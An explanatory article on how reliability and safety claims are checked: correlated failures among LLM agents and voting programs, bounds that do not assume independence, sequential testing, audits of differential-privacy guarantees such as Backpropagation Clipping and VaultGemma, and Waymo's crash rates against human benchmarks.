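Here c is the covariance, which is positive when the agents tend to fail on the same missions. In the same-model test it was 0.216. Multiplying the agents' reliabilities gave a 38.1% chance that both would succeed on a mission, but both succeeded on 59.7% of missions. The product was therefore conservative for a chain in which both must succeed. If the agents had been a primary and its backup, the same 21.6-point error would have been on the unsafe side, because both failed on 36.3% of missions instead of the predicted 14.6%.

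Writers often get the effect of correlation backwards for chains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that 20 steps, each 95% reliable, all succeed about 36% of the time, and calls this an upper bound because errors are often correlated. Bhardwaj likewise called the product "optimistic" for a chain of agents that share a model. The follow-up proves the opposite for two agents, yet in one of its registered hypotheses it still calls the product "anti-conservative" if the observed reliability is higher than the product.

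The product can still overstate a chain's reliability for other reasons. A developer may have tested each agent on cleaner inputs than the previous agent will supply, or left some steps out of the calculation. With three or more steps, the product can also be too high even when every pair of steps is positively correlated. Suppose that three steps each succeed half the time and each pair succeeds together 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if the steps were independent. All three could succeed together only 2% of the time, while the product is 12.5%.

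Long runs by a single agent raise the same issue. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), code edits by an agent running GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of the drop. If failures cluster like this, more runs will be free of errors than the product predicts. An agent can also recover from an error and finish the task, but the product counts that run as a failure.

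For two checkers that each miss 1% of harmful actions, shared failures are much more serious. If x is the share that both miss, then at least one checker misses 0.02 − x. With an overlap of 90%:

x = 0.9 × (0.02 − x)

x ≈ 0.0095

Both checkers would miss about 1 harmful action in 106, instead of 1 in 10,000. One checker alone misses 1 in 100, so the second would add almost nothing.

The 90% overlap is only illustrative here, because the agents in the experiment failed on nearly 40% of missions, and checkers that rarely fail might overlap less. If the odds ratio of 784 carried over instead, both checkers would miss about 1 in 142. But even a low overlap makes the independent calculation badly wrong. An overlap of 10% gives about 1 in 550, and the overlap would have to be as low as 0.5% to reach 1 in 10,000.

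Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers at two universities and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs used the same incorrect geometric shortcut, across several programming languages and AI vendors.

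Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which two better ones could outvote. The shared mistake was harder to remove, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. If three programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, their majority would fail on fewer than one.

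Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting improves the reliability of LLM-generated programs. Across 224 programming problems, voting among groups of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the gain expected under independence. The programs' failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, so a second program will not necessarily catch a rare failure.

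A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Bounds that do not assume independence

Developers can bound a chain's reliability without knowing how its failures are related. The worst case is that no two components ever fail at the same time, because each failure then spoils a different run and the failure rates add up. The best case is that the failures coincide as much as possible, so the chain is as reliable as its weakest component. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For m components with success rates p₁ to pₘ:

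max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

| Chain | Product | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents at 95%, four handoffs at 98% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Ten calls at 97.08% | 74.4% | 70.8% | 97.1% |
| Twenty steps at 95% | 35.8% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Four agents at 75% | 31.6% | 0% | 75.0% |

In Bhardwaj's five-agent example, dropping the independence assumption lowers the guaranteed reliability by only about four percentage points. But the lower bound guarantees nothing once the failure rates add up to 100%, which happens quickly with long chains or unreliable agents. For two checkers that each miss 1% of errors, the guarantee without independence is that both miss at most 1%, which is no better than with one checker.

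Measuring how often the agents succeed together gives a better bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this with four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions. They measured the success rate of each agent, each pair and each group of three, with a confidence interval for every rate. They then computed the lowest rate at which all four agents could succeed together that was consistent with those intervals. This gave a certified floor of 0.41 at 95% confidence. Without the groups of three, the floor was 0.25.

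All four agents actually succeeded on 53% of the missions. Most of the gap between 0.41 and 0.53 comes from sampling error, because 14 intervals must hold at once, which requires making each one wide. If the measured rates were exact, the joint success rate would be between 0.527 and 0.534.

The floor is still far more useful than the product of the agents' success rates or the Fréchet lower bound. If each agent succeeded about 61% of the time, as in a similar test with three agents, the product would be 0.14 and the Fréchet bound would be zero. But the four agents had all run on the same missions, so a simpler method, an exact binomial bound on their joint success rate, gives a floor of about 0.50. The search is therefore most useful when a company can test parts of a system together but not the whole system.

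A company might instead fit a statistical model of how its agents' failures depend on each other. Such a model can become more misleading as it gets more data. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents that each succeeded 60% of the time and all succeeded together 33.0% of the time. A common type of model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, matches the simulation's success rates for single agents and pairs, but infers from them that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time.

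Extra data narrowed the model's uncertainty around the wrong answer. Its 95% lower bound should have been at or below the true rate in about 95% of simulations, but it was in only 36% with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. When the simulated agents behaved as the model assumed, the figure was 94–96%.

The researchers chose the worst case that fitted the pair rates, so the simulation shows that this failure is possible but not that it is common. In the real data from four agents, the measured rates for single agents and pairs limit the joint success rate to between 50.8% and 55.6%. A model that matched those rates could be off by at most about five points, apart from sampling error.

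### Stopping when the dashboard looks good

The bounds above also assume that a team decides how many missions to run before seeing the results. Many teams instead watch a dashboard and release the product when the numbers look good. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it invalidates an ordinary confidence interval.

Suppose a company requires a success rate above 80%, and its agent's true rate is exactly 80%. The agent has a 4.4% chance of succeeding on 14 missions in a row, so a planned test of 14 missions would seldom pass it by mistake. But if a dashboard shows the latest 14 missions and the team waits until all of them are successes, the agent will eventually pass, after about 110 missions on average.

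A sequential test lets the team look as often as it likes. The version in the follow-up works like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each mission at odds that would be fair if the success rate were 80%. For one size of bet, a success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and a failure halves it. If the success rate is 80%, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average:

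0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

If the chance of success is never above 80%, whatever happened in earlier missions, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the team can certify the agent as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of certifying it wrongly. With this size of bet, a perfect agent needs 26 successes, compared with 14 in the planned test. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 runs of an agent with a true success rate of 80%, using six sizes of bet, and at most 4.7% of the runs produced a false certificate.

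Later failures do not cancel the certificate, which makes it easy to misread. In one check of the software, the researchers followed a successful certification with 340 consecutive failures, and the certificate remained in force. This is correct under the theorem, but the certificate is evidence only that the agent exceeded the required rate at some point. A customer needs separate monitoring to know whether the agent still does.

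### Preregistration, scope and corrections

The follow-up is much easier to check than the first paper. Besides the formulas and library, Bhardwaj and colleagues released the contracts, mission generators, scoring code and analysis scripts. The records of individual missions are available only on request, so an outsider who wants to repeat the analysis without requesting them must pay to run the missions again.

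Preregistration also makes the results more credible. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can vary models, prompts and settings until they get the result they want, and lists optional stopping, switching outcomes and selective reporting among the risks. Bhardwaj and colleagues had preregistered the vendor hypothesis, so readers can see that it failed. They disclose that they chose the odds ratio as their main measure for this hypothesis only after seeing the data, but the hypothesis also fails on the measure they had registered. They stored the registration in their own code repository rather than with an outside registry, and acknowledge that this is weaker evidence of when they wrote it.

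The paper defines a certificate as a bound together with its assumptions and its scope, which covers the mission types, model versions and arrangement of agents. A change to any of these ends the guarantee. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat from one release to the next, so a certificate held by a company using that name would have lapsed with each release, even with no change to the company's own software.

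Bhardwaj and colleagues also corrected their own work. An earlier version of the follow-up reported that the fitted model's coverage collapsed in a simulation, but the model's assumptions were true in that simulation, so its coverage could not have collapsed. They also describe a bug that made an earlier script for this experiment count software errors as failures of the bound and report zero coverage for calculations that had never run. The current version uses a new simulation and includes a control.

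The main experiment was large, but all 18,000 missions used a handoff in which both agents had to succeed, an arrangement where multiplication is conservative. The tests of backups and voting, where multiplication is unsafe, were smaller and exploratory. Bhardwaj and colleagues also wrote the contracts and the scoring code, and they were evaluating methods from a library that Bhardwaj's company develops.

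The models in the main experiment were small and failed often. Two additional tests used stronger models from Meta and xAI as the first agent. The Meta test lost 1,365 of its 2,000 planned missions, nearly all because the model returned empty answers. The lost missions may have been the ones it would have failed, and the remaining 635 included only one joint failure. This test therefore provides little evidence about how strongly the agents' failures are related.

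The test with xAI's Grok 4.5 lost only 99 missions. Of the remaining 1,901, Grok failed on 1.7% and the second agent, Mistral Small, failed on 5.9%. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together on about 2 missions. They did so on 33, because Mistral Small failed every time Grok did. Failures can therefore coincide even when they are rare and the models come from different vendors. But because this was also a handoff, Grok's mistakes may have caused Mistral Small's.

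## Proved privacy bounds and the audits that test them

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record in the data behind it. Researchers defined it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau and several large technology companies now use it. Language model developers want it because their models sometimes repeat training text word for word, including personal details.

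The limit is a conditional guarantee, like the verdicts of Amazon's logic-based checker. It holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the formula for several agents by checking the assumption behind it. An outsider can test a privacy bound more directly, by attacking the system and seeing whether it leaks more than the bound permits.

### How ε limits an attacker

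A differentially private program adds random noise, so that removing one record from its data barely changes the probability of any output. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the standard definition. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set A of possible outputs:

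P(M(D) is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in A) + δ

In machine learning, M is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained model. Suppose an attacker examines a model and guesses whether a certain record was in the training data. If A is the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes", the definition becomes a limit on the attack:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

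At ε = 0.21, e^ε is 1.23. If we ignore δ, an attacker who wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of the models trained without the record can correctly answer "yes" for at most 1.23% of those trained with it. The definition also applies with D and D′ swapped, which gives a second limit. Together, the two limits cap how often an attacker can be right when a coin toss decides whether the record is included.

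| ε | Highest ratio of true to false positive rate | Highest share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.23 | 55.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

At ε = 10 the bound is close to vacuous, since it permits an attacker who is almost always right.

Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn about them. Even with a small ε, people can still draw conclusions about someone from other people's records. If sales data show that most people named Joe like a certain drink, anyone can guess that a particular Joe likes it, whether or not he was among the customers.

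### What δ and the protected unit mean

The term δ allows for rare events in which the ε limit fails. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, gives an extreme example. A program that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes that person's data can satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/n. A useful δ is therefore much smaller than 1/n.

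Methods that add bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise do not fail outright in this way. Their guarantee corresponds to many pairs of ε and δ. In an example from the draft, the same noise gives ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A company could advertise the lower ε without adding more noise, so ε means little without δ.

The unit of privacy is the thing by which neighbouring datasets differ, such as one person, one purchase or one passage of text. Near and Darais imagine a customer who buys 610 of the 632 lattes a coffee stand sells in October. If the unit is one purchase, the guarantee covers each latte only individually, so an attacker might still discover that she bought hundreds. If the unit is one customer, the guarantee covers all 610 together. Near and Darais recommend the customer or user as the default unit, and consider the choice of unit in many ways more important than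 the value of ε.

### An audit of a claimed ε of 0.21

In February 2022, researchers published Backpropagation Clipping, a method for training neural networks with differential privacy. Their code trained a model that read handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, and they claimed a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The same month, *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) showed that the code did not provide that guarantee.

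The auditors needed one training example whose presence would be easy to detect. They tried 25 images with deliberately wrong labels, training 1,000 models on each, and kept the image that gave the clearest difference. They also added a checkerboard pattern to its corner. They then used 2,000 more models to choose the attack's rule, which was to guess that a model was trained on the image if the model's loss on it, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, was below 2.64.

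They then discarded all these models, because chance would have exaggerated the leak if they had reported the same results they used to choose the image and the rule. For the real test, they trained 100,000 new models on the standard set of 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus the odd image.

| | Attacker answers "yes" | Attacker answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the image | 4,922 | 95,078 |
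| Trained without it | 174 | 99,826 |

Under the claim, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.174% can have a true positive rate of at most 0.216%, or 216 of every 100,000 models trained with the image. The attack found 4,922 of every 100,000, so it exceeded the claimed limit even though it missed 95% of these models and was a poor detector by most standards.

Rearranging the attack limit turns the two rates into a lower bound on ε:

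ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

The observed rates give 3.34, but they are subject to chance. In a small audit the problem can be severe, because one true positive and no false positives would make ε infinite. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used Clopper–Pearson limits, taking a low value for the true positive rate and a high one for the false positive rate. They made the limits strict enough that the chance of an error was below 1 in 10 billion:

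ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln 16.39 ≈ 2.796

The auditors reported this as ε > 2.79, about 13 times the claimed value. An auditor can also hold ε fixed and calculate a lower bound on δ, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes. If ε were the claimed 0.21, these results would require a δ of at least 4.2%, more than 4,000 times the claimed δ.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

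### A valid proof and noise 4,096 times too small

The auditors traced the leak to the order of two operations. At each training step, the program takes a batch of 4,096 images and calculates a gradient for each one, which is a list of the changes to the model that would reduce its error on that image. Private training clips (shrinks) any gradient that exceeds a size limit, then adds noise. The noise must be proportional to the sensitivity, which is the most that any one image can change the result.

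Backpropagation Clipping applies its limits inside each layer of the network, so that one image contributes at most 0.01. Its code set the noise as if averaging over the batch reduced this limit to 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024. This would have been correct if the program had clipped before averaging.

The program averaged the error signals before clipping them. Dividing by 4,096 reduced an image's error signal of 40 to just under 0.01, so the clipping step left it unchanged. One image could therefore change the result by as much as 0.01, and the noise was 4,096 times too small to hide that change.

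The theorem that connects noise, sensitivity and ε was still true, but it did not apply to this program. A simple test of the code would have exposed the mistake, though rereading the proof would not have. A batch of 4,096 images cannot produce a gradient larger than 4,096 times the claimed sensitivity, but this program's gradients exceeded that limit. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy programs with very similar errors.

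The designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which lowers the model's accuracy considerably. The model did achieve 98.9% accuracy, but that figure was therefore unsupported as a result for private training. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) recommends that once an audit has refuted any claimed ε, nobody should cite the program's accuracy as achievable at that ε.

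### VaultGemma and text that appears more than once

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, has a much better documented guarantee. Google trained it privately from the start, and *VaultGemma* (2025) gives all three parts of the guarantee together: ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so a sequence is roughly 700 or 800 words of English and may contain several short documents or part of a long one.

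So for any single sequence, an attacker's true positive rate can be at most about 7.4 times the false positive rate. The bound is much weaker for text that appears in several sequences. Google states that repeated sequences count as separate units, and it sampled some documents up to seven times, though it sampled most sources fewer than three times.

Applying the definition repeatedly shows how fast the protection weakens. Suppose that D₀ contains two copies of a passage, D₁ one copy and D₂ none, and let P₀, P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that training on them produces a model in A:

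P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₂ + (1 + e^ε) × δ

With k copies, ε becomes kε, and δ is multiplied by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). For VaultGemma this gives:

| Sequences containing the text | Highest ratio of true to false positive rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 403 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 |
| 13 | 196 billion | above 1 |

The bound becomes vacuous once the same information appears in 13 or more sequences. If someone's home address appears on 20 web pages, for example, the published guarantee puts no useful limit on what the model reveals about it. The actual leakage may be far smaller, because this calculation assumes the worst case at every step, but Google did not publish a tighter bound for repeated text.

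The guarantee also covers only the model's training. Google reused a tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) that it had built without differential privacy, so the bound does not cover anything the tokenizer's vocabulary reveals about the text used to build it.

Google also tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original text. It counted a continuation as memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. VaultGemma produced no memorised continuations, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some.

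This test provides some evidence about repeated text, where the theorem provides little. Because it ran the real software, it could also have exposed a serious implementation error. But the sample was small compared with the 13 trillion tokens of training data. If the samples were independent random draws, the rule of three would put the memorisation rate below 3 in a million, which would still allow around 390,000 memorised passages among the roughly 130 billion 100-token passages in the data. This is only a rough estimate because Google spread its samples evenly across its collections.

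The test also detects only near-copies that follow the right 50-token opening, so a model that gave a person's address in answer to a question would pass. VaultGemma may also have done better on the test because it is a weaker model. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3, and a model that retains less overall will probably also memorise less.

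### The checks in SP 800-226

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, its guidelines to help organisations understand software vendors' privacy claims. Its example is a vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy does not support a promise that absolute, because it only limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any given output.

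In the final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) arrange the checks as a pyramid in which each layer depends on those below. In the 2023 draft, the top layer is ε and the unit of privacy. The middle includes the correctness of the algorithms and the accuracy of the results. The bottom covers the security of the original data, who has access to it, and whether the organisation needed to collect it. Noise in the published results does not protect people if hackers steal the original records.

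The draft describes ε ≤ 1 as strong protection in most cases and larger values as less certain, although many organisations use values up to 20. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the final version warns that values above 10 may not give meaningful protection. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 falls in the draft's less certain range.

The main parts of the two claims compare as follows.

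| Check | Backpropagation Clipping | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed ε | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| Claimed δ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unit | One labelled image | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Software | The designers' own code | Library components within Google's training system |
| Practical test | Attack showed ε > 2.79 | No memorised text found in about a million samples |

A buyer who compared only the first row would have chosen the false guarantee. Near and Darais warn against comparing ε across different units or different values of δ, so the values would not be directly comparable even if both guarantees were true. They also note that it may be impossible to define a good unit for text. An email that one person writes about another contains information about both, and a sequence of 1,024 tokens corresponds to neither person.

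The draft strongly recommends well-tested libraries over custom code. Near and Darais had reason to know the danger of custom code, since both were among the six designers of Backpropagation Clipping. They also call for future standards to include software audits. To help make claims easier to compare, Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed that NIST host a public database of systems that use differential privacy.

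### Cheaper ways to find errors

Training 200,000 models is practical only when the models are tiny. Refuting VaultGemma's ε of 2 with 95% confidence by the 2022 method would take about 60 training runs, half with a chosen sequence and half without it, even if the attacker never made a mistake. Google's single run used 2,048 specialised chips.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed a way around this in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023). The auditor prepares many unusual examples and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. The auditor then trains one model and guesses which of the examples it was trained on. If ε is 2, each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right. The chance of 24 guesses all being right is below 5%, so that result would refute the claim with one run instead of 60.

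Real attacks are rarely that accurate, and the planted examples all affect the same model, so their effects can obscure one another. A one-run audit may therefore find a lower bound well below the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) and *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) address how close that bound can get to the true ε.

Cebere and colleagues avoid large-scale training by inspecting the program as it runs. Their tool runs the program on one dataset and records every noisy value. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, replacing the new noisy values with the recorded ones. Any remaining difference in code that should not depend on the private data reveals a leak. The tool also measures how much the inputs to each noise step changed between the two runs and compares this with the sensitivity the programmer declared.

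In their example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. The doubled count is 6 with three records and 8 with four. This difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so two runs are enough to expose the error. The same comparison should have caught the error in Backpropagation Clipping, where one image could change the gradient by thousands of times the declared amount.

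Cebere and colleagues applied the tool to 12 open-source privacy libraries and reported 13 violations of varying seriousness. In Synthcity, which generates artificial data, one setting reduced the noise to zero. A program from MOSTLY AI could use the privacy budget twice on the same column but count it once, so the true ε was double the reported one. Opacus, a widely used library for training neural networks, leaked the size of the dataset, which matters mainly when the dataset is small. The 13 also appear to include an error in SmartNoise SQL that made the reported privacy loss too high, which reduces accuracy but does not expose anyone's data.

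The researchers stopped examining each program at the first error they found, so the count is not an estimate of how many errors these libraries contain. They found none in JAX Privacy, which supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise components. That is reassuring about those components, but Google wrote its own code to sample the training data and connect the parts. Cebere and colleagues report that most privacy violations arise in this kind of connecting code.

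### Why a passed audit is not a proof

An audit produces a lower bound on ε, and a proof produces an upper bound. If the audit's lower bound is above the claimed ε, the claim is false, apart from a small chance of sampling error. If it is below, the claim may be true, or the attack may have been too weak. If Tramèr and colleagues had chosen an image that was hard to detect, they could have found nothing, even though the noise was 4,096 times too small.

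The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, so one counterexample refutes a claim to meet it, but no finite number of failed attacks can prove the claim. Even training a million models with the same image would only measure the leak for that image more precisely, without showing whether another image leaks more. Cebere and colleagues point out that their tool can likewise miss an error that appears only with unusual data or in 0.01% of runs.

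A passed audit can still be useful evidence if it would probably have caught the errors programmers tend to make. To judge this, a reader needs to know which guarantee the auditors tested, which datasets and attacks they tried, and how much of the system the attacker could see. Without these details, "passed a privacy audit" could mean that the finished system withstood a strong attack or that one component withstood a weak one.

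A developer needs a proof about the program itself to show that no dataset breaks the bound. Specialised programming languages can provide one, but Cebere and colleagues report that few developers use them, because they are hard to learn and to combine with existing software. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show, without revealing the data, that it ran a particular algorithm. The proof does not establish that the algorithm is private, so a company could prove that it faithfully ran an algorithm that adds too little noise.

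## Waymo's crash rates and the miles needed to support them

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities and publishes their crash rates. The rates come from public roads, so they measure safety in real use rather than in a test. Their value still depends on how sound the comparison with human drivers is, and some of them are based on very few crashes.

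By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports results for three main outcomes, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
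| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts were calculated from the published percentages and differences. Waymo plots its intervals as error bars, so the intervals above come from an exact Poisson calculation on the counts that treats the human rate as known. The Poisson distribution models the number of events over a given number of miles, much as the binomial models the number of failures in a given number of trials.

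The largest reduction, 95%, is based on the fewest crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report rates someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal, and it requests reports only for crashes first recorded as serious or fatal. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash "unknown". Adding two missed serious crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

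Waymo's reported crash reductions have changed little as the miles have accumulated. They were 92%, 83% and 82% at 170 million miles, and 94%, 82% and 82% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Each release includes all the earlier miles, so this agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, at 96%, with an interval of 87–99%. No type was significantly more common than among human drivers. In the June 2026 data, rear-end collisions show the smallest reduction in injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

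### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own mileage is still too small for a comparison. It then weights each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there, because they spend more time in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often per mile. The weighting can't account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

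The crash rates being compared must also use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When a Waymo taxi hits someone else's car, the fleet records one crashed vehicle, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 instead would make the taxis look more than 75% worse than they are.

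Companies also report minor collisions that few drivers would call the police about. Federal rules have required Waymo to report very slight contacts, and in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Counting such collisions can greatly raise a crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares automated cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Every group, including the human drivers, had at least 14 crashes per million miles, while the police-reported rate for human drivers in the area is about 2.4.

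Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbags, but people don't report every injury crash either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

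### An independent count with a different benchmark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, took another approach. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read operators' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes that met their other criteria, they excluded 78% as too minor. This avoids any correction for unreported human crashes, but it relies on judgement.

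Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval of 60–75%. Injury crashes were 81% less common. It is unknown whether anyone was hurt in another seven crashes, but if people were hurt in all seven, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 72%.

Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

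San Francisco shows how much the benchmark matters. Waymo gives its own injury-crash rate there as 0.67 per million miles.

| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's 0.67 is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 6.71 | 90% |
| Waymo's, without the correction for unreported crashes | 4.56 | 85% |
| IIHS's | 1.27 | 47% |

The correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference between the highest and lowest benchmarks. The remaining factor of 3.6 presumably comes mostly from geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urbanized area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use. The 47% reduction is too pessimistic because it compares all of Waymo's reported injuries with only the human-driver injuries that were reported to police. With IIHS's own count of Waymo's crashes, the reduction is 76%, though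 that figure is based on about five crashes.

IIHS's method also has a weakness, because it relies on descriptions written by the operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to reports from all operators. The model screened out 7.5% of the injury crashes because their descriptions omitted the injury, which was recorded in another field of the same report. Teoh and colleagues also found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report. If that share holds for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 49 could be added to the 64, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

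Another objection is that a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles, 31 were empty, and Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for the overall result, but we can't tell from the injury figure alone how safe a passenger is.

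Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers, because it wants to know what happens when its taxis replace ordinary driving. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a ride with a sober, attentive friend needs a different benchmark, but nobody has reliable mileage for such drivers. The reduction in claims is nearly as large when the comparison is limited to newer cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall population over 25 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

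The insurance trade group NAMIC says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

The rule of three applies to miles as well as trials, so the rarer an event is among human drivers, the more miles a fleet must drive without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than theirs.

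| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The last row is the calculation that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made famous in 2016, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance changes with each year's death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, at which 224 million miles would be enough.

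A safe system can easily fail this test. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. It would have to drive much further to show that it was safer than human drivers.

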